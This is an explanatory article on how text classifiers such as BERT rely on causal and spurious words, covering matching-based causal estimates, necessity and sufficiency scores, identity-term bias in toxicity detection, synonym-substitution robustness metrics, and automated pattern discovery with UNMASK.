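# Causal and Spurious Features in Text Classifiers, and Robustness to Meaning-Preserving Changes

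## Text classifiers and the words they rely on

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. People use them to sort film reviews into positive and negative, news items into topics, and online comments into abusive and harmless. Developers collect texts that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its answers match those labels as closely as possible, so nobody writes the sorting rules by hand.

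Training gives weight to any word that helps predict a label. Some of these words express what the label means, while others only tend to appear with it. A classifier that relies on the latter can score well for years and then fail when circumstances change. Another known weakness is that replacing a few words with synonyms can change a classifier's answer, even though the text still means the same thing. Researchers have often suspected that the two weaknesses are connected.

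### From word weights to transformers

The simplest useful text classifier is a bag-of-words logistic regression, which ignores word order. It reduces a text to a list of counts *x*, one for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies each count by that word's weight in a list *θ*, and adds up the products. The logistic function turns the sum *s* into a probability:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose training gives "wonderful" a weight of 2.0, "Spielberg" 1.2 and "boring" −2.5, with every other word near zero. The text "wonderful Spielberg film" sums to 3.2, which gives a 96% probability that the review is positive. "Boring Spielberg film" sums to −1.3, which gives 21%. In the negative review "I walked out of the new Spielberg film", only "Spielberg" has a weight far from zero, so the sum is about 1.2 and the classifier labels the review positive with 77% confidence.

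Giving each word a single weight is crude because a word's meaning can depend on its context. Wang and Culotta (2020) observed in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* that "joke" is positive when a reviewer says a comedian tells good jokes, but negative when the reviewer calls a film a joke. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented a model without this limitation in *BERT*. The model is a transformer, a neural network that represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers and recomputes that list at each layer using the lists for all the others in the text. By the last layer, the numbers for "joke" depend on the words to its left and right.

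Devlin and colleagues trained BERT in two stages. For pre-training, they took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word fragments at random, masked most of them, and trained the network to predict the original fragments from the surrounding text. The standard version of BERT computes 768 numbers for a special marker at the start of every text. To fine-tune the model for a particular task, the researchers fed these numbers into a new output layer, with one set of weights per label, and adjusted all 110 million parameters on labelled examples. A task with two labels adds only 1,536 weights, and fine-tuning takes at most a few hours on one graphics processor.

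Nobody can look up BERT's weight for "Spielberg", so to find out whether the classifier relies on a word, a researcher has to edit the text and see whether the output changes. A strong correlation in the training data does not show that the classifier relies on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) examined classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In its data, having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second was associated with ten times the odds of a contradiction, but the paper found no reliance on this combination in either BERT or RoBERTa, a later model of similar design.

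Far more capable language models can now classify a text from a written instruction alone, but older fine-tuned classifiers are still useful. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned models of the BERT family with instructed GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks, two of them film reviews. The fine-tuned models were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Newer language models have since overtaken GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weakens the accuracy comparison more than the cost comparison.

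### Words that express a label and words that accompany it

Wang and Culotta trained a bag-of-words classifier on 10,662 sentences from film reviews and looked at the words with the largest weights. The strong positive words included "Spielberg", along with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". "Seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a stronger negative weight than "failure". "Spielberg" gets its weight because many of Steven Spielberg's films had good reviews, even though a director's name expresses no approval. "Wonderful" also predicts a positive review, but because reviewers use it to praise.

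Wang and Culotta call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label. A causal word (or causal feature) is a word that meets this condition. A spurious word correlates with the label in the training data but does not help to determine it. The causation in question runs from the word to the correct label of the text: put "dreadful" in place of "wonderful" and the correct label changes, put "Kevin" in place of "Spielberg" and it does not. People find the distinction fairly easy to apply. Two annotators reached 96% agreement, and most of their differences came from slang and abbreviations. Of the 264 heavily weighted film-review words that they labelled, 90 were spurious. (Wang and Culotta then trained a second classifier to sort words automatically, using matched pairs of sentences.)

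Ordinary training does not draw this distinction. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) argued in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* that statistical learning uses any information a feature carries about the label and offers no definition of a spurious feature. They therefore used a causal definition, in which a spurious association comes from confounding, such as a common cause. For example, when Spielberg directs a film, reviews are more likely to mention his name, and also more likely to be positive because he affects the film's quality. Their own linear classifiers gave high positive weight to "romantic" and high negative weight to "horror", though naming a film's genre does not express an opinion of it. Language models under standard training still often exploit such shortcuts, as Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling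 Spurious Correlations*.

The usual test of a classifier does not detect the problem. Developers set aside a random portion of the labelled texts before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. Because the training and test portions come from the same pool, they contain the same spurious correlations. If 90% of the sentences that mention Spielberg are positive in the training portion, roughly 90% are positive in the test portion too, so a positive weight on his name raises the test score. The mistake shows up only when the data change, for example, when Spielberg makes a bad film.

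Dividing the test texts into groups also reveals a classifier's reliance on spurious words. The majority group contains texts in which a spurious word points to the correct label, such as positive sentences containing "Spielberg". The minority group contains texts in which the word points to the wrong label, such as negative sentences containing "Spielberg" or positive ones containing "Seagal". If 100 test sentences mention Spielberg, 90 positive and 10 negative, a classifier that calls all of them positive has an accuracy of 90% overall, 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on whichever group it handles worst, is therefore 0%.

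### Identity terms in toxicity detection

The harm is slight with film reviews but greater in toxicity detection, where websites use classifiers to find abusive comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive a person out of a discussion. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to the sentence "I am a gay man".

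This happened because the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Since about 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic, these figures imply that a comment containing the word had a roughly 58% chance of being toxic, six times the average. A classifier that treats the word as evidence of abuse is therefore right more often than wrong on its training data.

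Ordinary testing was of little help here too. The random test set held 31,866 comments. If "gay" was as common there as in the full data, about 160 of them contained it, and fewer than 70 of those were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged all the harmless ones would lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Dixon and colleagues therefore built a separate set of 77,000 sentences, half of them abusive, by inserting identity terms into templates. They also trained a second version of the classifier with 4,620 extra harmless passages that contained the affected terms. On the template sentences, the new version's false alarm rate varied 29% less from term to term. On the ordinary test set, the chance that a random toxic comment scored higher than a random harmless one was 96.0% for the old version and 95.9% for the new, too close for a developer with only that test set to tell them apart.

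Later work has reduced this fault but not removed it. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) found less of it in the sixth version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, than in the first, but still some. Two existing classifiers flagged 7.8% and 31.2% of harmless examples from *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, as toxic. *When to Invoke* (2026) reports that large language models can also be over-sensitive to mentions of minorities when they moderate comments.

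Ravuru and Srivastava report current figures for worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a large set of online comments. They formed 16 groups by crossing eight demographic identities with the labels toxic and non-toxic. A fine-tuned BERT classified 92.6% of comments correctly overall and 59.0% in its worst group. RoBERTa, usually the stronger model, was less accurate in its worst group, at 55.7%.

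### Edits that change the label and edits that keep it

Group accuracy requires knowing which words are suspect. Another way to probe a classifier is to edit a text and compare the answers before and after. A counterfactual example is a text minimally edited so that its correct label changes, and a good classifier should change its answer. A meaning-preserving perturbation leaves the meaning of a text, and so its correct label, as it was, and a good classifier should give the same answer as before. Here is one sentence edited both ways:

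- Original, negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."
- Meaning-preserving perturbation, still negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality."
- Counterfactual example, now positive: "The characters, cast in entirely believable situations, are never estranged from reality."

The original and its rewording come from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). The paper's attack program found the synonyms, and an older type of neural network than BERT gave the two versions opposite labels.

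*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) defines the contrast formally. Let *f(x)* be the classifier's answer for text *x* and *O(x)* the correct label, and suppose *f(x) = O(x)*. The classifier is fickle on an edited text *x′* if *O(x′) = O(x)* but *f(x′) ≠ f(x)*. It is obstinate on *x′* if *O(x′) ≠ O(x)* but *f(x′) = f(x)*.

Text classifiers of the late 2010s could fail both when edits reversed a text's label and when rewording preserved its meaning. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, with no unnecessary changes. A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews scored 80% on original test reviews and 51% on the revised ones, no better than guessing. BERT fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. Its accuracy fell much further, from 86.0% to 11.5%, when Jin and colleagues reworded 1,000 film-review sentences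 to make it misclassify them.

These two drops measure different things, because the crowd workers wrote their revisions without regard to any classifier, while the attack program tried many synonyms and kept those that made the classifier do worse. Rewording without such a search seems fairly harmless. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o remove label-correlated wording from film reviews while keeping the sentiment, and BERT's probabilities changed by less than one percentage point on average, though they tested only one training run.

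Attack programs may not always preserve meaning. In Jin and colleagues' study, human judges gave the original and attacked film-review sentences the same label 92% of the time. But Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Both findings can be true, because a sentence may lose its exact sense and still read as a bad review. Chen and colleagues give the example of "race" in "the whole race of human kind", for which a thesaurus might offer "competition". Some of the collapse in accuracy under attack is therefore due to poor synonyms.

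A classifier can pass one kind of test and fail the other. A program that answered "positive" to everything would never change its answer under rewording, but it would also keep that answer after every counterfactual edit that should change it. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) therefore treats the tests as complementary. Improving one result can worsen the other. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT on sentence pairs with random synonym swaps, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but the share of antonym edits after which the model wrongly kept its answer rose from 56% to 63%.

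### Accuracy before and after an attack

A synonym-substitution attack is a search for synonym replacements that make a classifier change a correct answer. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test texts. Accuracy under attack is the share of *all* test texts that the classifier still gets right after a given attack has tried to change the answer. The attack success rate has a smaller denominator, since an attack can only spoil answers that were right to begin with. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right before an attack and 300 after it:

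| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Attack success rate | (900 − 300) / 900 | 66.7% |

The success rate equals one minus the ratio of the two accuracies, as *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* (2024) states. By this formula, Jin and colleagues' attack on BERT has a success rate of 86.6%. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100% minus the success rate, which would give 33.3% instead of 30% in the example, so figures with similar names can differ for the same classifier.

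Accuracy under attack also depends on the attack, since a more persistent search finds more errors. A high figure may mean only that the search was weak. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because it measures the share of test texts for which researchers can prove that every permitted substitution leaves the answer correct. It can never exceed accuracy under an attack confined to the same substitutions. If 300 of 1,000 texts survive the attack and a proof covers 250 of them, certified accuracy is 25%, and a better attack might still succeed on the other 50.

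### Causal words and resistance to rewording

Relying on causal words could plausibly make a classifier resistant to rewording. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work that attributes both failures on changed data and failures under attack to spurious features. If a classifier's answer depends only on causal words, replacing any other word with a synonym cannot change it, so an attacker has fewer words to target.

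But causal words have synonyms too. In the invented classifier above, "wonderful Spielberg film" had a sum of 3.2. Suppose an attacker replaces "wonderful" with "marvellous", which has a weight of zero because it was so rare in the training reviews. The sum drops to 1.2, and the answer is still positive only because of the spurious weight on "Spielberg". If that weight had been removed before the attack, the same substitution would have reduced the sum from 2.0 to zero, which favours neither answer.

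## Finding out which words are causal

Two annotators can sort a few hundred words by hand, but a collection of labelled texts can contain tens of thousands. To sort them automatically, a program has to estimate whether a text's correct label would change if one word were replaced with another. The most direct method would be to replace a word such as "refreshing" in many sentences and ask people to label the results. Doing this for every word would cost too much, so researchers look for pairs of existing sentences that are similar apart from the word being tested.

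### Matching sentences

Wang and Culotta took each sentence *s* that contains a word *w*, removed *w*, and searched the data for the sentence *s\** that has the most similar context but does not contain *w*. Both sentences already had labels, with *y* = 1 for positive and *y* = −1 for negative. The treatment effect of a word is the average change in the label that its presence causes when the context stays fixed. The matching estimate of it is the average difference over the *N* sentences that contain the word:

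τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s\*)

For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one, so this pair adds 1 − (−1) = 2 to the sum. "Smoothly under the direction of Spielberg" is matched with "it works under the direction of Kevin". Both come from positive sentences, so this pair adds nothing.

The formula gives the average label of the sentences with the word minus the average label of their matches. Suppose "refreshing" and "Spielberg" each appear in 20 sentences, 18 of them positive, so both words have an average label of 0.8 and the same correlation with the label. If 8 of the 20 matches for "refreshing" are positive, the matches average −0.2 and the effect is 1.0. If 17 of the 20 matches for "Spielberg" are positive, they average 0.7 and the effect is only 0.1.

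To measure similarity, Wang and Culotta passed up to five words on either side of *w* through BERT and joined the outputs of its last four layers into one vector. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

The method separates causal from spurious words less clearly in real data than in the invented example. Among eight heavily weighted words from film reviews, the spurious words had estimated effects very similar to those of the causal ones. The ten-word window may be part of the reason. If a reviewer praises a Spielberg film outside that window, the closest match may be a sentence about a worse film by another director, and the formula then counts the difference between the films as an effect of Spielberg's name. Matching removes confounding only when the compared context contains everything else relevant to the label. Some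 words also have no close match in the data.

Match quality also helped identify causal words, which tended to have closer matches. This may be because many adjectives fit where "enjoyable" stands, while fewer words fit where a director's name stands. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second model, a logistic regression that classifies words instead of texts. Its inputs include the estimated treatment effect, the effect calculated from only the five closest matches, several measures of match quality, and the word's weight in the original text classifier. In the film-review version, average match similarity received a weight of 1.3 and the treatment effect 0.8.

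They judged 200 to 300 hand-labelled words to be enough to train the word classifier, though they had fewer for the two toxicity datasets. The results below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), which here means the probability that the word classifier rates a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random causal word. Guessing scores 0.5. For the last column, they trained the word classifier on the other dataset with the same task, without any word labels from the target dataset.

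| Dataset | Labelled words | AUC, same dataset | AUC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 264 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 219 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 113 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 117 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are moderate, but the task is hard because every word in the test already had a strong correlation with a label. Transfer lowered the score on two datasets and raised it on the other two. The paper's text describes the tweet result as 6% worse after transfer, which contradicts its table. A score of 0.776 means that the classifier puts more than a fifth of spurious–causal pairs in the wrong order. Many of its mistakes involved causal words too rare to have good matches. Wang and Culotta used the resulting ranking to delete words from the text classifier.

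They credit Michael Paul with a similar idea in 2017. Paul matched texts by propensity score, the estimated probability that a text contains the word given the rest of its content, and selected words by their estimated effects. Two texts can have the same score but little else in common, which is one reason to compare contexts directly.

### Why a causal word can have a small effect

Even a perfect estimate of the treatment effect can miss a causal word. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", replacing "excellent" with a neutral word leaves the sentence positive because of "marvelous". The label difference is therefore zero, although "excellent" is clearly causal.

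Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, measured how much a word's effect depends on the rest of the sentence in Kindle reviews. They coded the labels as 0 and 1, so effects can range from −1 to 1. For each positive word, they counted how many more positive than negative words the rest of the sentence contained. With no surplus, the average effect of a positive word was 0.547. It fell to 0.459 with a surplus of one, 0.289 with two and 0.239 with three. The average effect of negative words weakened similarly, from −0.493 to −0.207.

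A word's effect really is smaller in sentences that contain other enthusiastic words, so a better estimator would not help. A program that calls a word causal only when its effect exceeds, say, 0.3 will tend to reject causal words that reviewers use in such sentences.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Cheng and colleagues proposed to replace the treatment effect with two quantities from the work of Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern theory of causation. For a positive word, they are:

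- **Probability of necessity (PN):** given a positive sentence that contains the word, the probability that it would not have been positive without the word.
- **Probability of sufficiency (PS):** given a negative sentence that lacks the word, the probability that adding the word would have made it positive.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) had already applied both to text. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification* (2024) applies them to a classifier's internal features instead of words.

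Both definitions refer to something nobody can observe, because a sentence either contains the word or does not, and we only see its label in one of those cases. Let *Y*(1) be the label the sentence would have with the word and *Y*(0) the label it would have without it, where a label of 1 is positive and a label of 0 is negative. Let *a* be the observed probability of a positive label when the word is present in a given context, and *b* the observed probability when it is absent from the same context.

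The derivation needs two assumptions. The first is the one that matching also makes: once the context is fixed, nothing else that influences the label also influences whether the word appears. Then *a* is the probability that *Y*(1) = 1, and *b* is the probability that *Y*(0) = 1. The second is monotonicity, which for a positive word means *Y*(1) ≥ *Y*(0): adding the word never turns a positive sentence negative. With both assumptions in place, there are only three kinds of sentence left, and their shares follow from *a* and *b*:

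| Label without the word | Label with the word | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | *b* |
| Negative | Positive | *a* − *b* |
| Negative | Negative | 1 − *a* |
| Positive | Negative | 0, by monotonicity |

The first row holds because a sentence that is positive without the word must stay positive with it. A total share *a* of the sentences is positive with the word, which leaves *a* − *b* for the second row.

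For PN, look only at sentences that are positive with the word, a share of *a*. Of these, *a* − *b* would have been negative without it. For PS, look only at sentences that are negative without the word, a share of 1 − *b*, of which *a* − *b* would become positive. Therefore:

PN = (a − b) / a

PS = (a − b) / (1 − b)

The treatment effect is *a* − *b*, the numerator of both. For negative words, the same argument applies with the labels exchanged.

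Suppose a positive word raises the probability of a positive label from 0.20 to 0.90 in a neutral sentence, and from 0.70 to 0.95 in a sentence that already contains praise:

| Context | *a* | *b* | Effect | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Already positive | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

PS barely changes, because it measures what the word does to the sentences that still have room to change. PN falls as steeply as the treatment effect, as it should, because no single word is necessary when others already make a sentence positive. The advantage over the treatment effect therefore comes entirely from PS. Cheng and colleagues ranked words by a weighted sum of PS and PN and got the best accuracy with equal weights. In the example, that sum falls by a third between the two contexts, while the treatment effect falls by nearly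 two thirds.

PN and PS are calculated entirely from *a* and *b*, so if a director's name appears to raise the probability of a positive label because the context leaves out the quality of the film, both quantities will contain the same error. PS can also magnify it. When *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.95, the effect is a negligible 0.02, but PS is 0.40. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging PS only over negative sentences, where *b* is usually low.

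Monotonicity is also doubtful, since "not excellent" is worse than "not terrible". Cheng and colleagues concede that negation breaks the assumption, which leaves only upper and lower bounds on PN and PS. Let *d* be the share of sentences that the word would turn from positive to negative. The share it turns from negative to positive is then *a* − *b* + *d*, and *d* is at most the smaller of *b* and 1 − *a*. In the neutral sentence above, *d* is at most 0.10, so PN lies between 0.78 and 0.89 and PS between 0.88 and 1. The formulas give the lower bounds, which is tolerable when negation is rare.

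### What necessity and sufficiency add in practice

To turn the ranking into a classifier, Cheng and colleagues treated the top-scoring words as causal (the top 20% worked best) and the other candidates as spurious. They then fine-tuned a model with an extra training term. It rewards the model if deleting the spurious words leaves its internal representation of a sentence nearly unchanged and deleting the causal words changes it a lot. (The formula as printed has the sign reversed and would reward the opposite.)

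They tested the result by training on one review dataset and testing on another, using one dataset of food reviews and two of film reviews. Spurious words often lose their correlation with the label when the dataset changes. For example, "and" correlates with positive labels in film reviews but not in Kindle reviews. Three training datasets, two test datasets for each and three pretrained models gave 18 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning. The new method did better in all 18, by 0.1 to 4.9 percentage points and by 2.0 on average. With BERT, the largest gain was from 81.3% to 84.4%, for a model trained on film-review sentences and tested on food reviews.

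The margin over older causal methods is smaller. Cheng and colleagues also ran four methods based on treatment effects, including matching, and their own method beat all four in 14 of the 18 cases. With BERT, it beat matching by an average of 1.1 points. It is hard to tell how much of that gain comes from PN and PS, because they tried weights between 0.5 and 1.5 for the extra training term but never removed it.

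A more direct test is whether PN and PS identify spurious words better. In the 2025 paper, they did so on all three datasets, judged against labels that an OpenAI language model produced and people then checked. The evidence is weaker in an earlier workshop paper by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations*, which used the words labelled by Wang and Culotta's annotators. It scored each method by the share of the words it picked out that were truly spurious.

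Ranking words directly by PN and PS instead of by treatment effect raised this share from 0.348 to 0.393 on film reviews but lowered it from 0.421 to 0.289 on Wikipedia comments. When the researchers used the quantities as inputs to a trained word classifier, PN and PS scored highest on all four datasets. But their score on Kindle reviews, 0.412, was below the roughly 0.44 expected from picking at random, since annotators had marked 119 of the 270 candidate words as spurious.

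### Whether any single word should count as causal

All these methods assume that some words are causal. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, rejected this assumption for tasks meant to test language understanding. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature is informative about the label on its own. With two labels, this means *p*(*y* | *x_i*) = 0.5 for every word *x_i*. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence and does not decide from that word alone. If "amazing" predicts positive reviews, they argue, this reflects how often reviewers use the word in each of these ways, and a program that relies on it has learned something about reviewers rather than about language. They conclude that all simple correlations between words and labels are spurious.

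They also explain why real datasets never look like this. Imagine that someone collects texts from a perfectly balanced source but discards a fraction *r* of the negative ones that contain "amazing". For every 50 positive texts with the word, 50(1 − *r*) negative ones remain, so the positive share is

p = 1 / (2 − r)

Discarding 18% of them is enough to raise it from 50% to 55%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 55% and only makes the imbalance more certain. The test statistic that Gardner and colleagues use for a word that appears *n* times is

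z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

where *p̂* is the observed share. At 55%, *z* is 1 for 100 appearances and 10 for 10,000. A cautious threshold that allows for testing 28,000 words at once is about 5, so the same slight bias goes unnoticed in a small dataset and is overwhelming in a large one.

A three-label version of the test flagged a very large number of words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "there" were among the strongest signals. Models had learned these biases. When Gardner and colleagues gave a fine-tuned classifier single words as input, the predicted probability of each label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* for that label than for the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledge that a classifier may treat a word differently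 in a full sentence.

Taken literally, the competency view makes "wonderful" as spurious as "Spielberg", so there is no point in looking for causal words. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that correlation with the label is the wrong criterion for spuriousness. For example, "pizza" and "amazing" may both predict positive reviews, as in "the pizza was amazing". Some reviewers might dislike pizza, but hardly any would use "amazing" as a criticism. Changing "pizza" to "movie" in that sentence usually preserves the label, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

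Eisenstein then showed with a miniature grammar that correlation and causal influence can come apart in both directions. A word can predict the label without influencing it, as "pizza" does. A word can also influence the label without predicting it. Imagine a dataset with equal numbers of these four sentences:

- "The soup was delicious" (positive)
- "The soup wasn't delicious" (negative)
- "The soup was disappointing" (negative)
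- "The soup wasn't disappointing" (positive)

"Delicious" appears in one positive and one negative sentence, so the word alone gives no information about the label, as a competency problem requires. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the label in both sentences.

The same example shows a weakness in the treatment effect. Matching "was delicious" with "was disappointing" gives a difference of +2, and matching "wasn't delicious" with "wasn't disappointing" gives −2, so the average is zero. The formulas for PN and PS also give zero if one computes *a* and *b* across all four sentences, because monotonicity fails, although both quantities equal 1 under their definitions. Matching works on actual reviews because they are far from this balanced, but every average over contexts hides some of a word's effects.

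A causal word helps determine the label together with its context, but it need not determine the label alone. The competency view is more useful as a warning about how a classifier uses a causal word. Gardner and colleagues themselves grant that relying on "amazing" is useful if the only aim is to classify film reviews accurately.

Joshi and colleagues make the distinction explicit with the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS). A director's name is low on both, and a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is high on PN but low on PS, because removing it often changes the label, but adding it to an arbitrary sentence does not reliably produce any particular label. They define spuriousness as 1 − PS, so they call both words spurious. They admit that, by a strict reading, this makes every word spurious, since some context can always change its effect. Under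 the definition used here, "not" is a causal word, but a classifier would be wrong to predict "negative" whenever it appears.

Testing for that mistake is harder than testing for reliance on a name. A tester can replace "Spielberg" with "Kevin" and check that the answer stays the same, but replacing "not" should change the answer. The tester instead has to keep the suspect feature and change the label by changing other words, which can make the example harder for unrelated reasons. Joshi and colleagues examined RoBERTa, which tended to predict that one sentence follows from another if they share most of their words. On pairs where this prediction is wrong, it scored 56.2% in one test set and 93.6% in another, largely because the first used grammatical constructions that were rare in the model's training data.

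No statistic computed from labelled texts alone removes the need for judgement. Eisenstein concludes that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task, such as knowing that an actor's identity should not affect the sentiment of a review. Wang and Culotta supply this knowledge to their word classifier through hand-labelled words, and Cheng and colleagues supply some of it by assuming that a word's influence always runs in one direction.

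### From correlation in the data to use by the model

How a word relates to correct labels, the subject so far, is a separate question from whether a particular classifier uses the word. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK, a program they released in August 2026, to answer the second question by editing texts. It starts from suspected patterns, which need not be single words, and requires no human annotation.

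In the first stage, GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should not matter for the task. It writes each one as a line of code that returns yes or no for any text, such as "the second sentence contains 'no', 'not' or 'never'". On MNLI, which contains sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing faulty and duplicate ones left 172.

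In the second stage, the program runs every pattern on 5,000 labelled examples and keeps those significantly associated with a label, with the odds of that label at least 1.5 times higher when the pattern is present. The association must then hold in a separate 30% of the examples. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

Next, the program checks whether the classifier predicts the wrong label unusually often on texts containing a pattern associated with that label. If so, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without access to the correct label. GPT-4o retries edits that fail. In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. A pattern counts as exploited if removing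 it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa used six. Both relied on word overlap. When an edit reduced it, the predicted probability that one sentence follows from the other fell by up to 15 points. Negation in the second sentence raised the predicted probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. Three other patterns that predict contradictions influenced BERT but not RoBERTa. Analysing the training data could not have revealed this difference.

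The "always" and "never" combination mentioned earlier was the only pattern that neither model seemed to exploit. Removing it still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing some patterns that passed the test. But with only 27 usable pairs of texts, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it remains unclear whether the models use the pattern. Edits also often remove several patterns at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what each contributes.

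### Reweighting with the confirmed patterns

Because each pattern is a line of code, it can also split the training data into groups. For a toxicity classifier, one pattern gives four groups: toxic and harmless comments, each with and without the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava cut these groups to equal size, so that the pattern no longer predicts the label, and pooled the balanced sets for all confirmed patterns. They then retrained only the classifier's final layer on this pool, a method called deep feature reweighting. The lower layers still encode mentions of Muslims, for example, but the final layer should rely less on them to predict toxicity.

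On CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% but lowered its overall accuracy by 1.6 points. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy improved by even more, to 72.1%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using the same method with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic patterns replaced hand labelling with no apparent loss in accuracy. Six of the ten patterns contained identity terms, which together covered all of the dataset's eight identities except "male" and "female".

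The remedy does not work for every task. On MNLI, retraining BERT's final layer lowered accuracy by 3.4 points with no compensating gain in robustness. A better method there was to train a simple second model on the confirmed patterns alone, so that the main model learns mainly what those patterns cannot explain. This raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set designed so that relying on word overlap fails.

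An edit that changes a classifier's answer shows that the classifier uses the edited pattern, but not that the pattern is spurious. UNMASK relies for that judgement on GPT-4o, which is prompted to find patterns that are not logically necessary for the task. On CivilComments, one of the "spurious" patterns it found was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them had the largest effect of all, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. But insults help to make a comment toxic, so these words are causal. If the edited comments were still toxic, as the human check suggests, the drop points to a different fault in BERT, that it depends on explicit insults and misses abuse in milder language.

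### What the edits show about sentiment words

Film reviews gave the opposite result. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same procedure to one collection of short extracts and one of full reviews, and their edits barely changed BERT's probabilities. Of the twenty patterns that passed the statistical stage, thirteen occurred often enough to test, and BERT exploited none of them.

BERT can hardly have classified 92% of full reviews correctly without using these patterns, because they consist almost entirely of sentiment words: "superb", "excellent", "wonderful", "stupid", "crap" and "terrible". The edits had little effect because they had to preserve the sentiment. When GPT-4o takes "superb" out of a favourable review, it has to express the approval in some other way. A full review also averages 231 words and word fragments, with plenty of other praise. The test therefore shows that BERT does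 not depend on those particular words as long as the text conveys the same opinion.

That is encouraging for robustness to rewording, but only on average. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the mean shift, which can be close to zero even if a few edits change the answer completely. An attacker needs only one such edit per text. Suppose every review has 50 acceptable rewordings and one makes the classifier fail. Picking a rewording at random then causes an error on 2% of reviews, while searching through all 50 causes an error on every review.

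## Removing or down-weighting non-causal words

The most direct way to use a list of spurious words is to delete them from a classifier's vocabulary. A bag-of-words classifier with no entry for "Spielberg", for example, cannot use the name in its predictions. Less drastic methods reduce a word's weight or change how a neural network uses the features it has learned.

### Deleting spurious words

Wang and Culotta deleted words in order of their predicted probability of being spurious. They tracked the effect on the majority group of test sentences, where spurious words point to the correct label, and on the minority group, where they point to the wrong one. For film and Kindle reviews, they used AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive sentence above a randomly chosen negative one.

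As deletions continued, minority-group AUC rose by up to 20 points on film reviews and up to 30 on Kindle reviews, then levelled off. Majority-group AUC fell by about 20 points on both. On the toxicity datasets, minority-group accuracy rose by up to 20 points for Wikipedia comments and up to 30 for tweets.

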